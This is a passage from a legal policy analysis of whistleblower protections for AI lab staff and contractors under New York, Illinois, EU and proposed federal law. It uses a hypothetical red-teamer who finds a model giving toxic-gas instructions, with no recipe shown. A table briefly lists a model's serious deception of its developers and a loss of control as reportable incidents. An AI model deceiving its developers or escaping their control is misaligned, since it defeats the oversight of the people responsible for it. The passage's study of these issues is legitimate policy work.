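The main trap in New York's law is that, before going to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if the practice could endanger a child, or if she reasonably believes either that telling the supervisor would lead to destroyed evidence or physical harm, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. California has no such rule. Safety staff will often have met New York's requirement already because they report risks to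 managers every week, but an accountant who stumbles on a problem may not know that the rule exists.

Retaliation is also harder to prove in New York than in California. The section lets an employer defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds, and does not require clear and convincing evidence of them. Courts have generally applied the *McDonnell Douglas* test to these cases, which California no longer uses for whistleblowers. A researcher with missed deadlines and an angry manager could therefore lose in New York on evidence that would win in California.

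If she wins, the court may order the employer to reinstate her or pay her future earnings instead, restore her benefits, and cover her lost pay and legal fees. It may add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the violation was "willful, malicious or wanton". New York's law lists these remedies, which avoids the dispute over whether section 1107.1 allows damages. She has two years to sue and a right to a jury, unless she has agreed to arbitration. The court can make her pay the employer's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact, a risk that section 1102.5 does not create.

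### The Attorney General's call for reports

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that the alert was addressed to any worker with inside knowledge and did not name a specific company or investigation.

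The article mentions laws her office can enforce against companies, namely the RAISE Act, the state's SHIELD Act on data security, and federal statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It does not mention section 740 or any other law against retaliation. The RAISE Act could not have protected the workers, because it has no retaliation rule and does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Section 740 protects many of these workers, including those whose employer has broken no law, but a worker who went straight to the portal may have skipped the required warning to her supervisor. That warning also makes it harder to stay anonymous, because an employee who raises a problem with her manager will be the obvious suspect when the state asks about it a month later. The exceptions will cover some of these workers, and the state would help the rest by explaining the rule on the portal.

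From January, workers will have a second place to report. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The office must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, so an employee's report could go unread. The office is a public body under section 740, so the same rule about warning the employer applies.

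The amended act expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. Its transparency duties will widen what New York employees can report as violations, much as SB 53's did in California. This adds less protection than it did in California because section 740 already covers dangers that break no law. It would help most where a lab has published a false safety report about a model that is not itself dangerous.

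Enforcers' expertise may matter as much as the wording of the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The unit is too new to have an enforcement record.

### Illinois: both kinds of law

Illinois followed California more closely. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Many of the companies' main duties start only in 2028, including the rules on safety frameworks and independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). An Illinois employee who finds during 2027 that her lab has ignored its safety framework may therefore have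 no breach of the act to report.

The Illinois act protects "covered employees", the term California uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53, so it probably protects a similar group and leaves out contractors. That exclusion would be awkward because Illinois is the first state to require independent outside audits of frontier developers. The auditors will see as much as many employees do, but the act would probably not protect them because they work for someone else.

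Companies must give covered employees notice of their rights and an anonymous internal reporting channel, as in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal reporting duties among the act's distinctive features.

The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum penalty for repeat violations of the Illinois act at $3 million. New York's amended act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1million per violation. A fired researcher is unlikely to receive any of that money. According to BillTrack50's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois bill creates no private right to sue. But the bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the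 new law, so an employee who wants compensation will probably have to use the general act.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects a wider range of reports than California's section 1102.5. Since 1 January 2025 it has covered employees who report either a violation of state or federal law or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a government agency and need only a good-faith belief, while California and New York require a reasonable one. The remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal fees, up to $10,000 in additional damages and a $10,000 civil penalty.

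Long before SB 315, an Illinois safety researcher could report a danger even if it broke no law and did not threaten a minimum number of deaths. The new act gives her an anonymous channel and a notice that she might read. It also makes explicit that breaches of the AI rules count under the general law, although they would have counted anyway as violations of a state statute. The dedicated provisions therefore add less in Illinois than the very similar ones do in California, because Illinois's general law is broader.

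### The European Union's general directive

Unlike California, the EU wrote no separate retaliation rules for AI. Its Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) covers a list of fields that includes product safety, consumer protection, public health, the environment, nuclear safety and data protection. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and an employee normally sues under those national laws. Many member states missed the December 2021 deadline. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay.

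Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to reports of infringements of that act since 2 August 2026. Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the act from August 2025, and the European Commission opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But until August 2026, an employee who reported a breach of the AI Act alone could not rely on the directive. She was protected only if the same facts also broke the rules in a field the directive already covered, such as data protection, or if her country's law was broader.

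The directive covers many more people than any of the American laws discussed here. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers and trainees, along with anyone who works under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report, and companies that the whistleblower owns or works for.

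Two of those who fared worst under California law would be better protected under EU law. If a lab fired a researcher's husband because she had reported a breach of the AI Act, he would have his own claim. If it cancelled a testing firm's contract because one of the firm's evaluators had gone to the regulator, the firm could also challenge the decision, since the directive lists cancelling a services contract as a form of retaliation.

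A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the EU directive's scope. She may report to her employer or go straight to the competent authority, whereas New York generally requires her to try to warn her employer first. Employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered a detriment, the law presumes that the report caused the detriment, and the employer must prove that it acted for justified reasons. The directive also voids agreements that waive these rights, including advance agreements to arbitrate disputes, which California could not void.

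EU law also protects an employee who goes to the press if she has already reported to the authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or six in complicated cases. She may go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because officials are colluding with the company. This is close to what the Right to Warn letter called for, though a researcher who publishes too early loses her protection.

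The directive's weakness is that it protects reports of breaches, not of dangers. It defines a breach broadly, to include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the EU's rules, and employees may also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. A harmful practice outside the fields the directive lists still does not qualify.

This matters less for AI, because many dangers are also breaches under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include foreseeable harm to public health or safety that can spread at scale. A developer that releases a model with a known, unmitigated risk of that kind is likely to break the act. An American researcher with the same test results might be reporting a danger that breaks no law.

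Member states may also go further than the directive, and some do. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers reports of a likely danger to any individual's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. France protects reports of a threat to the general interest. Several American labs have offices in Dublin and Paris, and staff there can rely on these rules, but the rules are of little use to most of the labs' researchers, who work in California.

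### One contractor, ten lives

Suppose a large frontier developer hires a freelance red-teamer directly on a three-month contract. She finds that an unreleased model gives reliable instructions for making a toxic gas that could kill ten people in one attack. The lab has broken no law in the United States and has kept every promise in its safety framework. She tells the manager who supervises her work. When nothing has changed after two weeks, she writes to a public authority. The lab cancels her contract because of the letter.

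| Where she works | Does the danger qualify? | Does a contractor qualify? | Is she protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Only if the law treats her as an employee | No |
| New York | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Illinois | Yes, under the general act | Only if the law treats her as an employee | Doubtful |
| EU, under the directive alone | Only if it involves a breach of EU law | Yes | Probably, through the AI Act |
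| Ireland | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In California, the contractor's claim fails even if the ABC test makes her an employee, because the ten deaths her tests pointed to are far below the threshold in section 1107.1, and section 1102.5 requires a violation of law. If her tests had pointed to 60 deaths, the result would have depended on whether she counted as an employee.

New York's section 740 fits her well. It expressly covers individual contractors, the danger is specific and clearly substantial, and she warned a supervisor first. The lab's best argument would be that a model nobody outside the lab can use does not yet endanger the public. She could answer that the lab was preparing to release it, and that its refusal to fix the problem was a practice. If she had written to the Attorney General on the first day, she would have needed one of the exceptions, and it is hard to call a danger imminent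 when it would begin only with a release months away.

In Illinois, the dedicated provisions are unlikely to help her, since they follow California's on both contractors and thresholds. The general act covers the danger, but its three-part employment test resembles California's, so she has a fair chance only if she worked much as the lab's own staff do.

The directive covers contractors, so in the EU the argument would be about whether the lab had breached the AI Act. Ten deaths could still be a systemic risk, because the definition depends on whether harm can spread, and a model that gives the recipe to one user can give it to thousands. California counts the victims of a single incident, whereas the AI Act allows a regulator to consider all the attacks together. The act's code of practice lists chemical weapons among the risks that developers must assess. If the lab had complied fully with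 the act, she would have to rely on national law, and in Ireland a likely danger to one person would be enough.

Small changes to her working arrangements could alter her protection in New York, but not under the directive. If a testing firm employed her and dismissed her to please the lab, section 740 might not apply, because it covers dangers in the practices "of the employer" and the dangerous model belongs to the lab. She would also lose New York's protection if she worked for herself but paid an assistant, since she would then be an employer.

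## Federal bills and the displacement of state law

The red-teamer who warned of ten deaths had no claim in California, and federal law would probably not have helped her either. Since May 2025, members of Congress have made several proposals to protect AI whistleblowers. Some members have also proposed suspending state AI laws, which could remove part of the protection safety staff have now.

### Protection by industry and by contract

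Congress has passed separate statutes to protect workers who report safety problems at nuclear plants, airlines and railways, but none for workers at AI labs. Sayidali and colleagues call state law "similarly patchy" and name New York as the exception, although Illinois also protects workers who report dangers that break no law.

The federal standard that would suit safety staff best covers government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and sided with a police chief who had warned that too few patrols were making a parkway near Washington more dangerous. A federal employee can therefore meet the standard by warning about road accidents, while SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk.

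Employees of defence contractors already have similar protection under section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, which forbids contractors to punish them for disclosing a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In mid-2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An engineer at one of these companies could argue that the section covers her even if she never worked on the contract, because its clause about danger does not mention the contract. The company would answer that Congress wrote the section to police federal spending. No AI employee is known to have tested this argument.

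In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' employees from reprisals ordered by federal officials (Congressional Record, *Senate Floor*, 2026). That would matter if, for example, an official told a lab to fire a researcher who had complained to Congress.

On 9 October 2026 three representatives introduced a broader bill in the House to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission oversees most American businesses, so the bill would cover AI labs along with shops and social networks. Its focus on "wrongdoing" suggests that it may be less useful to people who report dangers that break no law.

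### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In 2024, he wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's exit and confidentiality agreements, according to his office's release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost any business that pays them for work, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. A tester at a small start-up could use it, as could a nurse whose hospital ignored a dangerous diagnostic model. An evaluator who works for a testing firm would have a claim against that firm, but probably not against the lab whose model she tested, because the lab does not pay her.

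The U.S. Senate's text protects reports of three things:

- a violation of federal law that relates to AI or that someone commits while developing, deploying or using it;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a lapse in security that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

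The bill calls the first two "AI violations" and the third an "AI security vulnerability". A reasonable belief is enough for all three. The security clause goes well beyond California's law because it doesn't require that anyone be at risk of injury. An engineer who found that visitors could copy a frontier model's weights onto a portable drive could report it without first working out what a thief might do with the weights.

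*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls S. 1792 the "gold standard" for federal AI whistleblower legislation. Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, and Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting people who disclose a danger. Its text is slightly narrower, because it refers to a failure to respond to the danger. If a researcher discovers that a model can design a pathogen and writes to the government the next day, the lab could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. She could reply that releasing the model without adequate tests was itself a failure, but she would be safer if the bill protected reports of the danger, as section 1107.1 does.

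Under the bill, an employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General or any member of Congress, so a letter to a single senator would clearly be protected. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has authority to investigate. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press, and it does not require companies to set up an anonymous channel or tell staff about their rights.

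The bill covers only a "lawful act" of reporting, which could exclude some reports that reveal trade secrets. Federal trade-secret immunity does not extend to reports of dangers that break no law, so an employer might argue that revealing a trade secret in such a report was unlawful and that the bill did not protect it. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

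An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill adopts the procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers, which splits the burden of proof much as California does. If officials find reasonable cause to believe her, they could order the employer to reinstate her while the case continues. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless she caused the delay in bad faith.

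The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit in some cases, but the employee must first file a complaint with the department, and the airline procedure allows only 90 days for that complaint. A researcher who spent four months looking for work before she saw a lawyer might lose the chance to file either one.

The bill also leaves the burdens of proof in court unclear. It applies the airline law's burdens to complaints at the department but, unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does not repeat them for lawsuits. An employer could argue that a judge should apply the ordinary meaning of "because of", under which an employee usually loses if the employer would have fired her anyway. Adding one sentence that applies the same burdens in court would fix this.

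An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. Her employer could not enforce a contract that waived these rights or required her to go to arbitration first. California cannot legally impose such a rule on arbitration.

The red-teamer from the previous example would have a strong claim under the bill. It covers contractors, a danger to ten people can be substantial and specific, and the lab had two weeks to respond before she wrote to the authorities. But the bill is still in the Senate committee that received it on the day Grassley introduced it.

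### Amendment 6115 to the defence bill

In June 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the defence authorization bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often try to attach measures that would struggle to get a vote alone. S. 1792 had covered contractors from the start, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

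The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists other amendments to the same bill, S. 4784, each with the note "ordered to lie on the table". The note means that the amendments were waiting for someone to call them up, not that senators had rejected them. Many amendments are never called up. No vote on amendment 6115 appears to have become public by early December. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill then, so the protections could yet reach the final text.

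### The Great American AI Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger proposal as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They circulated it for comment without introducing it. Section 113 copies most of S. 1792, including the coverage of contractors, the Labor Department route, double back pay and the rule against compulsory arbitration. However, it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law or related rules, and omits S. 1792's clauses on unaddressed dangers and weak security.

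Bullock argues that this makes the section nearly redundant. California, where most of the relevant employees live, already protects people who report violations of federal law. Employees need Congress's help when they find a serious danger where no law has been broken, and Bullock thinks it very plausible that lawful AI development could create such a danger.

That assessment is right about what employees may report, but it undervalues the section's other protections. A contract red-teamer in San Francisco who revealed a breach of federal law would have a clear claim without having to pass California's employment test. An employee would get double back pay and could take her case to a jury even if she had signed an arbitration agreement. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft is weaker than the California and Illinois laws in one respect, because it does not require companies to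 notify staff of their rights or give them an anonymous channel.

The draft may also protect more reports than its critics assume. Besides reports of AI violations, section 113 mentions "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A fired engineer could argue that the reference extends this protection to her, because the reference would otherwise have almost no effect in a section about private employers. The lab would reply that those paragraphs protect only government staff. It could also cite the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which mentions only reports of "a violation of federal AI law". An engineer deciding whether to risk her job should not have to rely on a cross-reference,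 and Bullock reports that Trahan's office was open to fixing the section.

### Suspending state laws on model development

S. 1792 would not preempt, or displace, state law. Section 121 of the June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and state rules on what happens after a developer deploys a model.

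Section 1102.5 would survive, because it applies to every employer and is not specific to AI. So would the common-law claim for wrongful discharge. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* confirms that the sponsors meant to keep general labour and workplace protections.

The draft would make SB 53's transparency duties mostly unenforceable. It defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy, and SB 53's safety frameworks deal largely with that work. Bullock expects courts to consider how a state law works in practice, regardless of its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the US Supreme Court set aside a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which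 only Congress could do. A few of SB 53's duties might survive the suspension, such as the ban on misleading the public about a model already on sale.

The draft's effect on the dedicated provisions is the least clear. Section 1107.1 applies only to companies that train very large models, so the exception for general laws does not cover it. Trahan's office listed SB 53 among the laws that the draft would "federalize" and mentioned whistleblower standards in the same answer. A lab would cite both points to have a claim dismissed.

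The employee could answer that section 1107.1 regulates how a company treats its staff, and that a lab can obey it without changing how it trains a model. Bullock's practical test supports her, since he expects preemption mainly for laws that companies can obey only by changing how they develop models. She would probably win, but the question might take years to reach an appeals court, and by then the three-year suspension could be over. In the meantime, a researcher who wanted to warn about a danger that broke no law would not know whether her main protection was in force.

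Even if section 1107.1 survived, it might protect few reports of breached transparency duties, because a lab cannot breach a duty that federal law has suspended. An accountant who relies on section 1102.5 for protection when reporting a false safety framework would face the same problem.

Whistleblower groups had warned Congress about this in December 2025, when it was considering broader preemption. In *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, the National Whistleblower Center and other signatories (2025) wrote that employees would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, also signed this one. They supported S. 1792 but opposed accepting preemption in exchange for it.

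Their warning is correct for a federal law that removes state duties without replacing them. It applies less to the June draft, which would have created federal duties closely modelled on SB 53's. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal as well as state law, so the accountant could report a breach of the new federal duty instead. She would risk losing protection if the state duties ended before the federal ones began, but a reasonable mistake about which law was in force might still save her claim, as Manuel Contreras's mistake about the Equal Pay Act saved his.

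The federal duties would also have differed from California's in ways that affect what employees could report. Under the draft, a loss of control or a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, but the draft omits California's category for models that deceive their developers. The table covers a case in which the federal duties are in force and a large lab in California punishes an employee for writing to a federal agency.

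| Report | Protection in 2026 | Protection under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| An accountant reveals that the lab broke its safety framework | Section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 and section 113 |
| A contract red-teamer reveals the same breach | Only if the law treats her as an employee | Section 113 |
| An engineer reveals that the lab hid a harmless loss of control | Usually none | Section 1102.5 and section 113 |
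| An engineer reveals that the lab hid a model's serious deception | Section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 if she is a covered employee | Both sections, if the deception was also a failure of the lab's safeguards |
| A safety researcher warns of a lawful catastrophic danger | Section 1107.1 | Section 1107.1, if it survives |

Most of these people would gain from the draft. The safety researcher in the last row, whom the Legislature wrote the dedicated provisions to protect, might gain nothing and might lose her only claim. Congress could remove that risk by adding state whistleblower laws to the list of exceptions.

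### The FRONTIER Act and the September Senate draft

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-safety part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 but left out the whistleblower section. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the nine sections described in the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the omission odd because the bill sets up a confidential channel that any member of the public can use to report incidents. An employee could use it too, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for doing so.

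The July bill poses less risk to California's dedicated provisions. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Bans on retaliation fall outside all three, so a covered employee could still bring a claim if she faced retaliation for warning about a danger that breaks no law. The sponsors aimed the clause at SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts, so it would still displace the state transparency duties, and employees would have to rely on section 1102.5 when reporting breaches of the federal duties that replaced them. Contractors would lose the federal claim that the June draft had offered.

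Senators were working on a separate bill in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, given the federal government power to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The duty of care would let any employee who reasonably thought a release was reckless report it under section 1102.5 as a violation of federal law.

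### The December bills and the new Congress

By December the politics of preemption had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which would displace stronger state laws: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. If Congress passed any of the three on those terms, section 1102.5 would still apply, and section 1107.1 should too, at least wherever it protects employees better than federal law does.

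Hashim and colleagues concentrate on regulators, testing and liability and do not discuss retaliation. Their comparison is short, so the bills may still contain whistleblower provisions. Even if they don't, each bill would make some currently lawful conduct unlawful, which would give employees more violations to report under general retaliation law.

The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so an employee could report an unapproved release. The SAFE AI Act would let the government set binding safety standards and limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. A researcher who found that her lab had secretly exceeded such a limit could report that as a breach of federal law.

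The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. A covered employee in California could then warn a federal official at work about a catastrophic danger, and section 1107.1 should protect her, since the evaluator would act for a federal authority. But most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act would help whistleblowers less in this respect because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

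The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that it has not passed lapses. That includes S. 1792, H.R. 9925, the MONITOR Act, the bill for whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, and the Senate's bill on contractors unless the House passes it first. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and start over in committee. The Great American AI Act and the SAFE AI Act were only discussion drafts and had made no formal progress. Amendment 6115 can still become law this year, but only as part of the defence bill. Grassley's party loses control of the Senate in January, though half of the original sponsors of S. 1792 were Democrats.

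## Do safety staff need their own statute?

California and Illinois have written retaliation rules for AI safety staff, New York decided that its general law was enough, and Congress has yet to choose. The case for special rules runs in five steps:

1. Some grave risks from AI break no law.
2. General retaliation law protects only reports of illegality.
3. Safety staff are in the best position to see these risks.
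4. Fear of retaliation keeps them silent.
5. The law should therefore give safety staff protection of their own.

The first four steps are at least partly true, but they support protecting reports of danger much more strongly than they support protecting one group of employees.

### Whether existing law already covers the danger

The expert group that Governor Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto argued that whistleblower laws focus too much on illegal conduct. Its example, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, was a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. That may be clearly risky but still legal. In a letter supporting S. 1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill, 22 organisations wrote that insiders' past disclosures often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's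 *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The expert group's example is now out of date, because SB 53 has since made it illegal for a large frontier developer to ignore its published framework. A federal duty of care would make many other reckless releases unlawful. Each new duty like these weakens the case for a separate danger rule.

Some gap will remain, because legislators mostly write duties for dangers they have thought of. An employee who discovers a new kind of danger may be the first to know a rule is needed. Even a duty of care might not help her if the company took every reasonable precaution and still built something dangerous.

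Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, told the committee in 2025 that existing law already covered whistleblowing about AI safety. They cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects complaints about unsafe working conditions, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they described as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety. But neither law covers the full range of AI safety concerns. Section 6310 is about workplace hazards, and a model that helps someone make a pathogen may pose no particular danger in the office where engineers built it. Sarbanes-Oxley is about corporate fraud, and officials at first read even that narrowly. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly's 2007 study of early claims under the act, found that they refused to protect employees who had reported fraud in general rather than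 securities fraud.

A harder objection is that officials may be unable to do much with a report of a lawful danger. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. But officials who learn of a danger can still question the company, alert other agencies or ask legislators to act. They may not learn of it from the company, because SB 53 does not require companies to report a catastrophic danger that has not yet caused an incident, beyond the summaries of risk assessments that large developers must provide.

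### A danger standard for every employee

California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of illegality, while the general laws of New York and Illinois also cover reports of dangers to the public. California's Legislature could have added similar words to section 1102.5. Every employee of every AI company would then have had the right to report a serious danger without having to show that their job involved critical safety incidents. Defenders of the dedicated provisions have some practical answers to this argument, but no good answer in principle.

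One possible reason for a separate statute is that a narrow bill was easier to pass. SB 53 affected a handful of companies, one of which, Anthropic, supported it, while a danger standard in the general law would also have affected hospitals, refineries and farms. Business groups do resist changes to the general law. CalMatters' *As More Californians Allege On-the-Job Violations, Labor Groups Say Bosses Retaliate* describes their opposition to a measure that would make retaliation claims easier to win. That measure was apparently Senate Bill No. 497, the source of the 90-day presumption, which the Legislature passed despite the opposition.

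A second argument for a separate statute is that section 1107.1, unlike section 1102.5, has no exclusion for trade secrets. If the Legislature had only extended section 1102.5 to cover reports of danger, the exclusion would still have applied, and a safety researcher might have gained a right that she could seldom use safely. The Legislature could, however, have given all employees the same advantage by amending the exclusion.

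Defenders can also point to the anonymous reporting channel, the notices of rights and the ban on contracts that silence employees. These measures suit companies whose work is unusually secretive, and it makes sense to require them of frontier developers in particular. But none of them has to depend on an employee's duties. A company can open an anonymous channel to all its staff as easily as to its safety team.

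### How Sarbanes-Oxley claims fared

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act combines narrow definitions with a burden of proof that is generous to employees, much like California's. An employee complains first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, and can then ask an administrative judge to hear the case from the start.

Moberly, a law professor, read every decision on complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, along with the judges' decisions up to June 2006, more than 700 in all. The table gives his results alongside OSHA's figures for two older industry laws in fiscal years 2003 to 2005.

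| Type of claim | Decisions | Employee wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, at OSHA | 361 | 13 | 3.6% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, before a judge | 93 | 6 | 6.5% |
| Nuclear safety law, at OSHA | 140 | 4 | 2.9% |
| Airline safety law, at OSHA | 194 | 19 | 9.8% |

Most of the employees who complained under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lost before anyone decided why their employers had punished them. OSHA rejected 66.7% of cases, and judges rejected 95.2%, because the complaint broke a procedural rule or fell outside the act. Some employees worked for a privately owned subsidiary or contractor of a listed company, and some had reported misconduct the act didn't cover. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline. The judges considered motive in only nine cases, and employees won five.

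Moberly concluded that laws limited to particular topics force officials to draw difficult lines and make employees describe their concerns in the statute's terms. He suggested that Congress consider broader protection and cited California's section 1102.5 as one model. Section 1107.1 is open to similar disputes, since an employee must show that she worked for a covered company, had covered duties and reported a covered danger.

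However, his figures leave out settlements, in which employees often get something. If settlements count as successes, employees succeeded in 16.7% of the cases that OSHA completed and 35.6% of those before judges. Low win rates are also common in other employment disputes. In the same years, the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints found in favor of 5% to 14% of employees, depending on the type of complaint.

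Employers' lawyers also said that many claims failed because the complaints were weak, according to the Center for Public Integrity's 2010 report *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims*. By then the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066. Moberly could not rule this explanation out, because the decisions do not show how much merit the claims had. But in most of the losses he studied, officials rejected the claim without weighing the evidence of motive, so weak evidence of motive cannot explain those losses.

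Some of the act's boundaries took years to settle. Congress doubled the deadline to 180 days in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), which is unrelated to the California paint case, the US Supreme Court held that the act protects employees of a listed company's contractors, 12 years after Congress put the word "contractor" in the act. If disputes over the term "covered employee" last as long, most of today's safety staff will have changed jobs before they learn whether section 1107.1 protected them.

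S. 1792 avoids several of these problems because it covers almost any employer and every employee. But it would use the airline procedure, including the 90-day deadline that defeated many early Sarbanes-Oxley claims, and depend on the same department's investigators. JD Supra describes a proposal for the 2027 fiscal year that would leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff, about two-thirds of the current number, to handle claims under the general workplace safety law. Claims under the airline law, and under an AI law modelled on it, would presumably go to a different office.

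### How claims fare under state law

Employees do not reliably win under general laws either. In *Why Whistleblowers Lose*, Modesitt (2013) examined 34 state-court opinions from the first quarter of 2012 that dealt with the substance of a whistleblower claim. Employers had won at the trial level in 26 of them (76%), including 22 in which the judge had ended the claim without a trial. They had won six of the seven California cases.

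This sample is small, comes from a commercial database, consists mostly of appeals, and omits cases that settled early. It also predates the California Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Lawson v. PPG*, which made claims under section 1102.5 easier to prove. Modesitt thought courts would be less likely to read a generally worded statute as narrowly as officials had read Sarbanes-Oxley, but her data do not test that.

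Whistleblowers have done better before juries. Modesitt cites a 2003 study by David Oppenheimer in which California whistleblowers won 63% of jury verdicts. Weak cases often end before trial, so this figure is a poor guide to an average complaint's chances. Still, it suggests that AI researchers who agree to compulsory arbitration may give up a favorable forum.

Employees who go to California's Labor Commissioner instead have done much worse, if Senate Bill No. 497's author was right that the office had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims. State law requires the Commissioner to report on these complaints to the Legislature, as in the office's *2020 Retaliation Complaint Report*. If the office accepted claims under section 1107.1 and listed them separately, legislators could eventually compare the dedicated provisions with the general law. The win rates available now can't be compared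 fairly because they come from different tribunals, periods and kinds of dispute.

### Who sees the danger first

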